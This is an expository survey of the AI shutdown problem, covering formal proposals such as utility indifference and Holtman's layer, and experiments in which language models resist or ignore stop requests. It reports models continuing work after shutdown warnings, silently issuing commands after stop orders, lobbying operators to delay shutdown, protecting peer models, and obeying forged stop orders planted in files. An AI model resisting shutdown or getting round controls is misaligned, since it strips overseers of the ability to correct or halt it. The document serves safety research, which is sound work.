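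In a self-driving car, engineers can put the emergency switch where nothing the car controls can damage it. Holtman considers protecting the switch hard only when an agent can create or take control of new equipment without limit, which he thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do. For such agents, the location of the switch matters less than whether the agent has a reason to interfere with it.

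Soares and colleagues want designers to remove the agent's reason to interfere with shutdown instead of counteracting it. If the agent is penalized for deceiving its programmers or blocking the button, it gains by looking for conduct that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Even if the agent finds no way to avoid the penalty, the designers have built a system that looks for ways around them.

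### Two utility functions

Soares and colleagues study the problem in a model with three time steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and takes a second action a₂. One utility function, U_N, scores its normal work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The designer has to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

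- the agent shuts down if the programmers press the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent a press;
- it has no incentive to cause one;
- it builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. The agent's incentive to prevent or cause a press then depends on c, the reward for shutting down. Suppose a day's work on the file server is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the operator will press the button. The agent could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either change would reduce the value of the day's work to 9 but leave c the same.

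| Reward for shutting down (c) | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With these figures, the agent leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the agent loses by influencing the operator, the closer c has to be to 10. Soares and colleagues prove that both kinds of failure occur in general, and point out that an agent with too large a reward for shutting down might deliberately cause harm to get the operator to press the button.

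Holtman's simulated car factory shows the same balance. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press the button, after which it is rewarded for electric cars instead. If each electric car earns 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press, and if each earns 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier one. It leaves the timing alone when each earns exactly 2. A designer cannot reliably set the balancing reward in advance, because the value of continuing changes as the agent works. For example, an agent that was initially indifferent to shutdown would have a new reason to stay on if it won a lottery.

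### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed, keeps the balance by adding a correction to the reward for shutting down:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if someone presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

If the operator presses the button, the correction f adds the value the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Suppose a clean shutdown is worth 3. If the agent leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 3 = 7, so it gets 10 whether or not the operator presses. If it gives up a unit of work to influence the operator, f is 9 − 3 = 6, and it gets 9 in both cases. Leaving the button alone is better, whatever the chance of a press. The agent still shuts down after a press because its second action cannot change f.

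An indifferent agent will not try to disable the stop button, but it will not try to keep the button working either. If it is writing a program to do some of the deletions, and a program that ignores stop signals is slightly quicker to write, it will write that one.

| Program | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | f | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys stop signals | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
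| Ignores stop signals | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

Under utility indifference, the agent writes the program that ignores stop signals, because the correction cancels the loss of 1,000. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss. An agent running a building site would not accept any inconvenience to make its heavy machinery respond to the shutdown button. By the same reasoning, it would not give up any work to repair a broken button. Utility indifference therefore fails both the condition about subagents and Carey's requirement that the system have some incentive to keep its shutdown module.

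The correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press, E[U_N | no press], rises to 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", since the agent arranges to be shut down whenever things go badly.

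### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. Causal indifference follows this idea by having the agent choose its first action to maximise

E[U_N | do(no press); a₁]

As in the working test, do(·) means someone sets the variable from outside. The agent can learn about the coin from the fact that nobody pressed the button, but not when the button is forced to stay unpressed. The coin remains fair, the arm is worth 5, and the agent gains nothing by building it.

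The agent would still write the program that ignores stop signals, because U_S doesn't appear in the formula. A designer could add it with a fixed weight w:

(1 − w) E[U_N | do(no press); a₁] + w E[U_S | do(press); a₁]

With w at 0.01, the program that obeys stop signals is worth 9.93 and the one that ignores them about −0.09. The agent cannot change w by influencing the operator, so it has no new reason to prevent or cause a press. But it prepares for shutdown as though the chance were always 1%, even when the operator is already reaching for the button. The method also requires U_S to describe a good shutdown, which Soares and colleagues consider difficult to specify. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby by dropping all its machinery at once, while taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

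### Thornley's theorem

These difficulties could be peculiar to particular utility functions. Thornley's theorems suggest otherwise, because they start from general conditions on an agent's preferences. Thorstad sets out the first theorem as a choice between three actions. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The theorem assumes that:

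- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- it likes a gamble at least as much when the better outcome becomes more likely;
- it does not mind how a gamble divides probability among outcomes that it regards as equally good;
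- it plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards;
- it cares about the results of manipulating the button, but not about the manipulation itself.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects after, and to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The only exception is an agent with no preference between the two.

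Perez notes that Thornley's theorems cover agents that interfere even when they must give something up to do so. How much they would give up depends on their patience. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 in every future round in which it is running and discounts each round by a factor γ. Its future is worth γ/(1 − γ), so it would give up as much as half of that to lower the chance of shutdown by 50 percentage points. This comes to 0.5 if γ is 0.5, 4.5 if γ is 0.9, and 49.5 if γ is 0.99. A designer can make interference unattractive by making the agent short-sighted, but a short-sighted agent is bad at long projects. Nayebi's guarantee for longer tasks, which held only for γ below 1/9, has the same drawback.

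Patience also matters in a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, discussed by Thorstad, about an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice there, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to means that shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, so the more states the agent can keep returning to, the less likely it is to favour shutdown.

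Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one. The criticism is fair because current models do apply what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly. The theorem shows that training data alone may not rule out resistance to shutdown, but it gives little indication of how likely resistance is.

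### Thorstad's reply to Thornley

Thorstad's main reply to Thornley (see the example of his dog above) is that the theorem concerns agents that nobody has asked to stop. If a request persuades the agent that continuing is dangerous, the theorem still applies, but the agent now prefers to be off. If the agent cares about respecting requests, it is no longer indifferent to manipulating the button, so Thornley's last condition fails.

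This is a good answer to anyone who cites the theorem as proof that agents will defy an explicit request, but it is less reassuring about the period before the request. Holtman's uncorrected factory agent lobbies people to delay pressing the button, then obeys at once when they press it. An agent whose only relevant preference is to stop when asked can satisfy that preference by making sure nobody asks.

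Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem rules this out, since it requires that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests. But an agent meets that requirement only if its respect for people covers requests they haven't made yet. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that designers need such training only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, and that someone would first have to show that it is so inclined. Lobbying in the factory requires neither inclination, only that the agent earn more before the button is pressed than after and be able to influence when it is pressed.

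### Holtman's corrigibility layer

Holtman argues that the indifferent agent neglects its own shutdown behaviour partly because of how Soares and colleagues model it. They place the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, so the agent and other processes can change it. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has a reason to protect that function, because a successor with different rewards would usually do worse by it. If the function includes instructions for shutdown, the agent protects those too.

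His safety layer starts with a correction much like utility indifference, which the agent calculates when people press the button:

f_c = V_N − V_S

V_N is what the agent could still have earned under its normal rewards, and V_S is what it can earn under the rewards that apply after a press. Without the correction, the factory agent lobbied at every level of influence above zero that Holtman simulated, but with it, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels he tested.

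The corrected agent still made no preparations for the button press. In one simulation, an outside process was going to disable electric-car production at step 10. The agent could have stopped the process at step 3 by building one car fewer, but it did not, and its factory then stood idle. Holtman therefore adds a second term, g_c, which subtracts 10,000 whenever the rewards still achievable after a press would fall below a set minimum. With g_c, the agent built one car fewer and stopped the process. It also chose to build a second assembly line that would stop on command, whereas without g_c it was indifferent to whether the line could be stopped. Because the penalty does not depend on when people press the button, it gives the agent no reason to lobby them.

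The term protects only what the rewards measure. In the factory, the rewards count finished cars, so the agent has no reason to ensure that a subagent building petrol engines can be stopped. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their subagents anyway, because the agents may need to redirect them later. This is plausible, but weaker than the rest of his argument, which rests on proofs.

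The layer does not make the agent guard the button either. If disabling the button would reduce the factory's output by 1% for one step, the agent leaves it alone. If disabling it would raise output by 1%, the agent either disables the button or presses it. Holtman's solution is to ensure that interfering with the button lowers output. In one design, a process inside the agent waits for regular signed messages that renew the agent's permission to run and treats their absence as a button press, much as Petrie's chips halt when their licences run out.

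A large enough reward can also lead the agent to abandon the layer. In a simulation with an outside briber, the agent dropped its correction function for 6 extra cars but not for 4. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. A much higher penalty would cause other problems, since the agent might devote large amounts of resources to protection against meteorites, or give in to threats that were barely credible.

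### Preferences between histories of equal length

Thornley's theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about when it is shut down. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer finishing ten folders in an hour to finishing five in an hour, but it has no preference between working for one hour and working for two. If it can choose how long to run, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

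When shutdown is uncertain, the intended result is an agent that never gives anything up to make shutdown more or less likely. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives the example of an agent that is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend time making an early shutdown less likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
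| Change the chances | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the chances. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each length. Interfering lowers the score from 4 to 3 at one length and from 9 to 8 at the other, so the agent leaves the chances alone. Cullen and colleagues compare this to how a person might act if they were certain that nothing they did could affect when they would die.

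To produce this neutrality, the training procedure puts the agent through the same small grid many times. The agent collects coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. On run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen that run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in the chosen length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent took the long route on its first two runs, the multiplier on its third is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot simply alternate and has to choose at random.

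Thornley et al. first showed in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that simple agents could learn this behaviour. The later work tested whether it carried over to grids the agents had never seen. Neutrality in the table is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. PPO and A2C are two standard learning algorithms.

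| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The new reward unexpectedly made the agents more useful, and the researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept them from overfitting to the training grids. In multiple-choice tests, similar training also roughly halved the probability that two small language models would give something up to influence their shutdown.

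Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't show how much value a neutral agent gives up. Suppose the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the time it has, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4. A neutral agent averages 3, while an ordinary agent always gets 4. If the later coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, and the neutral agent would still score a perfect 1 for usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they would be better off with the money. That reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

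The objection is strongest when an agent can easily choose how long to run and a longer run is clearly better. In the speech example, neutrality lowers the score by only half a point, and the agent still writes the best speech it can for each length. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but his colleagues list testing this as future work.

The approach also creates a safety problem, because the agent would not repair a broken shutdown button. The repair would make an early shutdown more likely, and the agent never sacrifices anything to change its chances of shutdown. Like utility indifference, the approach gives the agent no reason to attack the channel or to maintain it.

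### Agents that want to be shut down

An agent that wanted to be shut down would have a reason to keep the channel working. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work a secondary one. Conitzer credits a closely related proposal to Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), which also considers offering the agent access to its shutdown button in exchange for completing tasks.

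It is hard to get any work out of an agent whose primary goal is to shut down. Gunter and colleagues note that an earlier agent of this kind would shut down immediately if it could. Conitzer proposes placing the agent inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous capability would let the agent reach the button. An agent without such capabilities can't get out and turns to its secondary goal, while a more capable agent reaches the button and switches itself off.

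The easily reached button matters because an agent that wants to be shut down but has to persuade people to do it may behave badly on purpose, as in the case in the first table where c was 20. Conitzer also worries that the agent might delay shutting down until it had finished its secondary task, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stayed off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent that comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake may stay on to keep taking them.

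Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent people from ever creating a dangerous AI, but it needs four assumptions. For every dangerous set of capabilities, some lower set must be enough to reach the button. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger. That AI must immediately press the button. The developers must then stop creating stronger systems. Perez objects that no engineer can make the last assumption true. Conitzer shares the concern, since developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the agent went back to work.

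People could also come to depend on an agent that eventually finds a way to switch itself off. Such an agent would fail Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, because stopping it would do harm.

### What the agent must recognise as the channel

Most of these remedies assume that the agent's model of the world contains something it correctly treats as the shutdown channel.

| Remedy | Attitude to the channel | What the agent must recognise |
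|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A press and no press are worth the same | The observation that counts as a press |
| Causal indifference | Plans as if someone outside had set the button | The variable that the intervention sets |
| Holtman's layer | Indifferent to the timing of a press, but keeps shutdown possible | The press, and what shutdown requires |
| Equal-length preferences | No preference about when it stops | When it has shut down |
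| Shutdown-seeking | Wants the channel to work | The button, and what counts as being off |

A mistake in defining when the correction applies could bring back the incentive it was meant to remove. Suppose the file-server agent's correction applies when its flag changes to "halt". The agent then gets 10 whether or not the operator uses the flag. If the operator cuts the power instead, the correction doesn't apply and the agent gets nothing, so it has the usual reason to prevent a power cut. It may also delete the flag file, because it is indifferent to the flag's value and so has no reason to keep the file.

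The designer could add a correction for every way of stopping the agent, or try to make the agent understand shutdown in general. Researchers disagree about whether the second option is realistic. Soares and colleagues think defining shutdown for a sufficiently intelligent agent is quite complicated. Holtman's proofs avoid the difficulty by assuming a sensor that correctly reports whether people have pressed the button, and he sets aside the problem of an agent that fools its own sensors. Conitzer notes that designers may have to teach an agent its objective through imperfect training, which could produce a system that appears to pursue the right goal only in the situations they test.

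There are also reasons for optimism. If current models can learn what theft is well enough to recognise new examples, as Thorstad argues, they might learn to recognise shutdown in the same way. Thornley thinks that neutrality about the length of a run should be easier to teach than good values, because the rule is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts. He may be right about a single program in a grid, but it is harder to say when a run has ended if the agent delegates work. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped too, and an agent that measured its run by its own process could end on time while its subagents kept working.

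## Whether language models obey a stop instruction

Researchers can test language models by sending a stop request to a model while it is working and counting how often it stops. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the wording of the request and where the request appears in the model's input. Much of this variation comes from how language models receive instructions.

### Commands and data in one stream

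Some interrupts reach a processor through their own pin, but a language model that reads text has only one input, a sequence of tokens. The host program puts everything into that sequence, including the developer's rules, the user's request, file contents and command output. The program labels each piece with its source, but the labels are tokens too, and a model gives them weight only because of its training. The agent on the file server therefore receives the operator's "stop", a contract clause containing the word "stop" and a forged order hidden in a spreadsheet all as text, and has to work out which of them is a command.

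One part of this task is separating instructions from data, which means reading a sentence in a file without obeying it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Zverev and colleagues with a formal measure of this separation and lists remedies such as training models to ignore instructions embedded in data. The other part is the instruction hierarchy, the ranking that determines which instruction to follow when sources conflict.

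Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank the sources as system, developer, user and tool, from highest to lowest. "Tool" covers anything that a command or website returns. They define the ranking as a filter. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting from the top. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if at least one response is in both sets

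B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise

A lower-ranked source can narrow the responses that higher-ranked sources allow, but it cannot restore one they have ruled out.

Suppose the file-server agent can either delete the next folder or halt. The user has told it to continue until every old folder is gone, but the output of its latest command contains a notice to halt. The user's instruction rules out halting, so the agent ignores the notice. If the developer had told the agent to halt whenever such a notice appears, the developer's step would rule out deletion, and the agent would halt despite the user's instruction. A genuine stop order can fail because it arrives by a low-ranked route, as with the flag under OpenAI's Model Spec. The filter also can't settle a conflict between two messages from the same person, such as "clear the server" followed by "stop", without a further rule, such as the Model Spec's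 preference for the later instruction.

Guo and colleagues trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow the hierarchy. Each exercise paired a high-ranking instruction, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, with a short program that checked the response. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, and revised them after seeing which attempts failed. Training raised the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks as they went. The share stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer messages, and the trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat.

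None of the published exercises is a stop request, so these results show only that training can make a ranking more reliable. An operator would also want to know what happens in the remaining 12% of cases, because someone who wanted to keep the agent running would look for the messages that work.

Other models apply the hierarchy much less consistently. Among the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some usually followed the system message, some usually followed the user, and some were unaffected by the label. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly followed the user, although researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By adjusting that activity, they raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% in a test of four conflicts about formatting and style. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) similarly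 attributes some failures to a model internally giving too much weight to the lower-priority request.

The number of ranks may matter too. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), developers train models on fewer than five fixed ranks, and it is unclear whether the models can handle more. A company might want separate ranks for the operator, the operator's manager, a safety officer and an automated monitor, each of which could send a stop signal.

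### Noticing a stop request and acting on it

A model may keep working after a stop request because it never registers the request. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, run a routine health check on a server. After the first or second command, he sent a notice that the operation had been halted and that agents should issue no further commands. He appended the notice to the command's output in 20 runs and inserted it into the conversation as a message in another 20.

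The models did not stop in any of the 40 runs. They mentioned the notice in all 20 runs where it came as a message and in none of the 20 where it came in the output. In both cases they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the job. Moving the notice to a more prominent place got the models to notice it but had no effect on whether they obeyed it.

The result does not hold for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same set-up. It also depends on timing. GPT-4o-mini, which never stopped partway through the health check, always withdrew when a notice at login prohibited automated agents. Models may decline a job more readily than they abandon one, though the samples are small.

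*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that use websites. When users interrupted to add to a request, revise it or take part of it back, even capable agents often continued on assumptions that no longer held. Such an agent has failed to update its record of what the user wants, which is different from weighing the stop against the task. On the file server, it might keep deleting files from a list it made before the operator told it to stop.

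### The Palisade experiments

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, tested what models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. Thorstad calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far, and the rates below are the ones he reports. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

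With no instruction to allow the shutdown, three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply to the user's prompt reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction was to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

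Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that the persistent problem was largely limited to one of the thirteen models. He suggests the results for the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable if the question is whether models resist a clear order. For an operator, the condition with no instruction about shutdown matters more than he allows, because people who set up an agent to clear a file server may not think to tell it in advance how to handle a shutdown.

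The experiment also gives a rough measure of how well a sentence can convey lexical priority. For Grok 4, the strongest wording removed nearly all of the resistance that remained under the weaker wordings. The ranking still failed in 2% of runs, so it was not strict lexical priority.

### Ambiguity or self-preservation

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argue that the models had received two conflicting instructions and could not tell which mattered more, which is a simpler explanation than that they were trying to survive. They built a similar environment in which the user told the model to keep fetching maths tasks until it received the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. On the third fetch, the output warned that the next fetch would shut the model down, which would prevent it from submitting its answers.

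They then changed the user's opening message and measured how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once by fetching the next task.

| Instruction or condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep fetching tasks | 100% |
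| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No mention of shutdown at the start; the request comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. The third and fourth versions also eliminated resistance in 500 runs with o3 and o4-mini. The fourth row is the most informative, because a drive to survive should be strongest when the model expects to be erased. In the last row, Gemini did not resist shutdown once it had nothing left to finish.

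The 7% figure is less alarming than it looks because Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate fetch as non-compliance, including saving results or submitting answers early, whereas Palisade counted only runs in which the model got past the shutdown. The third instruction gave shutdown precedence. It also specified how to comply, because the model had sometimes ended its turn without fetching anything, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining which action counted as compliance.

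The warning's position may also have mattered. It appeared in a command's output, which ranks lowest in the instruction hierarchy, while the maths task came from the user. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, a model that applied the hierarchy strictly would have had some reason to favour the task.

With zero failures in 1,000 runs, the failure rate in that environment is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Google DeepMind do not claim that their wording works elsewhere, and they accept that resistance could return if someone modified the set-up. They also tested Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than their own. They conclude that behaviour this sensitive to wording is weak evidence for or against self-preservation, and that the greater concern is accidents in which neither the user nor the model intended harm.

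Ambiguity does not fully explain the models' resistance to shutdown. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of Palisade's runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, an instruction that leaves little doubt about which comes first. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4. Ambiguity also does not explain why the models so often put the task first. An assistant that was merely unsure might have stopped and asked, or chosen each option about equally often.

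A commenter on the post argues that the models' reasoning is worrying even if an instruction can override it. Like the coffee robot, the models reasoned that being switched off would prevent them from finishing, and this would apply to almost any task. One of the researchers replies that following instructions and trying to finish this particular task are enough to explain the results, without a general tendency to avoid shutdown. The two positions predict the same behaviour in this experiment but differ on models trained on much longer tasks, where the commenter thinks such reasoning will become stronger and harder to suppress with a sentence in the prompt.

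Researchers at the University of California observed that some models also act to keep other models running, a behaviour known as "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). It increased when models knew of other models in the scenario. The researchers suggested that models may be reproducing patterns from human writing, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Confusion about whether a maths task takes priority over a shutdown message would not by itself produce this behaviour.

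Threats of shutdown do not seem to be an especially strong trigger for risky behavior in more ordinary situations. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed 21 agents in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no malicious requests, and counted how often the agents did something risky, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data. The average rate was 20.9%, but it was 15.8% in scenarios about resisting shutdown or restrictions and 26.0% in those that tempted the agent to take a shortcut. Chen and colleagues suspect the rate was lower in the shutdown scenarios because developers have paid attention to shutdown in safety training. These figures are not comparable with Palisade's, because they measure harmful actions under pressure, not refusals of a stop order.

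The model's motive makes no difference to the operator watching contracts disappear, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem. Clearer wording can fix an ambiguous instruction, but it might only hide a preference for staying on.

### Newer models

Both sets of experiments used models from 2025. Biyani and colleagues tested seven newer ones in October 2026 with a method that can turn any recorded session into a shutdown test. They cut each recording at some point, inserted a stop request, and observed how the model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask a controlling program to check whether the request had a trusted operator's digital signature.

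The tests used 50 sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs to fix in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a set of recordings of developers working with coding agents. With six wordings of the stop instruction and ten insertion points per session, there were 63,000 tests in total. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

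These rates are far below the 88% to 95% in Palisade's first condition, but the experiments differ too much to show that models have improved. Biyani and colleagues told the models in advance who the trusted operator was and how to respond to a stop request, while Palisade gave no such guidance in its first condition. When Biyani and colleagues ran the tests without a trusted operator or a signature check, the rates on Terminal-Bench rose to between 3.7% and 47.5%, the range given in the first section.

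The models' stated reasons partly support both sides of the argument about ambiguity. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen 3.8 27B, which rarely used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. In the tests with a signature check, models resisted least when the wording was "the current task has been cancelled", which leaves the model nothing to finish. This fits Google DeepMind's result for requests that came after the task.

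A warning that 95% of the token budget had been used, followed by an order to stop, prompted some models to keep working. Kimi K3 treated the order as a deadline, responding, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, models disobeyed this message in 31.1% of Terminal-Bench tests, compared with 3.1% when the message said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt.

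Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses, or a little under 1% of all responses, came after a successful check. Doubt about the sender cannot explain these cases. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, however, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action, which looks more like a mistake about the controls than defiance.

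Progress through the task had no consistent effect on compliance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a session to 6.1% near the end, when more of its responses claimed that the work was almost done. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it stopped calling the requests suspicious.

A model may keep working after a stop instruction without notifying the operator. In the tests without a signature check, 77% of non-compliant responses contained no refusal or request for delay, only the model's next command. Searching for explicit refusals would miss most of these cases, so a monitoring system would have to check for commands issued after the stop instruction.

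### Stop orders from the wrong person

A model that obeys every stop request is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues planted a false stop order from a "human overseer" in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The models should have kept working. The table compares failures to ignore the false order with failures to obey genuine stop requests on the same benchmark.

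| Model | Ignored genuine request, with signature check | Ignored genuine request, no check | Obeyed planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

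When the models had no way to check the sender, those that ignored the most genuine requests were also the hardest to fool. Qwen obeyed none of the planted orders, while Gemini obeyed 26 of 32. Only DeepSeek did fairly well at both obeying genuine requests and ignoring planted ones. Thirty-two trials per model are too few to rank the models precisely, but the pattern is what one would expect if they differed mainly in how suspicious they were rather than in how well they could tell real orders from false ones.

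The signature check reduced non-compliance on Terminal-Bench for every model except DeepSeek. Fable 5 went from ignoring 23% of genuine requests to ignoring none. It isn't clear how much of the reduction came from the signature itself, because the same change also named a trusted operator and added a reminder to each request. Being told that a legitimate stop procedure exists may make a model more likely to comply, even if it never uses the check.

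The earlier case of a stranger who shut down an agent by using its owner's display name comes from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents continuously for two weeks with their own email accounts, storage and access to a chat server. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people could talk to it through the same channels. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and the experiment produced eleven case studies.

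Shapira and colleagues distinguish displayed identity from verified authority. A model that reads only text cannot directly check who sent a message or what the sender has the right to order; it receives only a name that the chat program has put into its input. The agents in this experiment could also edit the files containing their own operating instructions, so an impostor who fooled an agent once could have changed whom it trusted from then on. A stop instruction needs at least as much protection against forgery as any other powerful command, particularly if the agent will delete or hand over things as it shuts down.

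### Saying "stop" and stopping

When a language model writes "I am stopping now" or "I refuse to be switched off", the text has no effect until the host program acts on it. This is easy to overlook because researchers study language models through what they write. A report that a model "accepts shutdown" may mean only that the model wrote that it would.

Some tests measure only which words a model chooses. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios. The paper notes that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or intention to survive. The test also does not show what a model that chose STOP would do if it had tools and a half-finished task.

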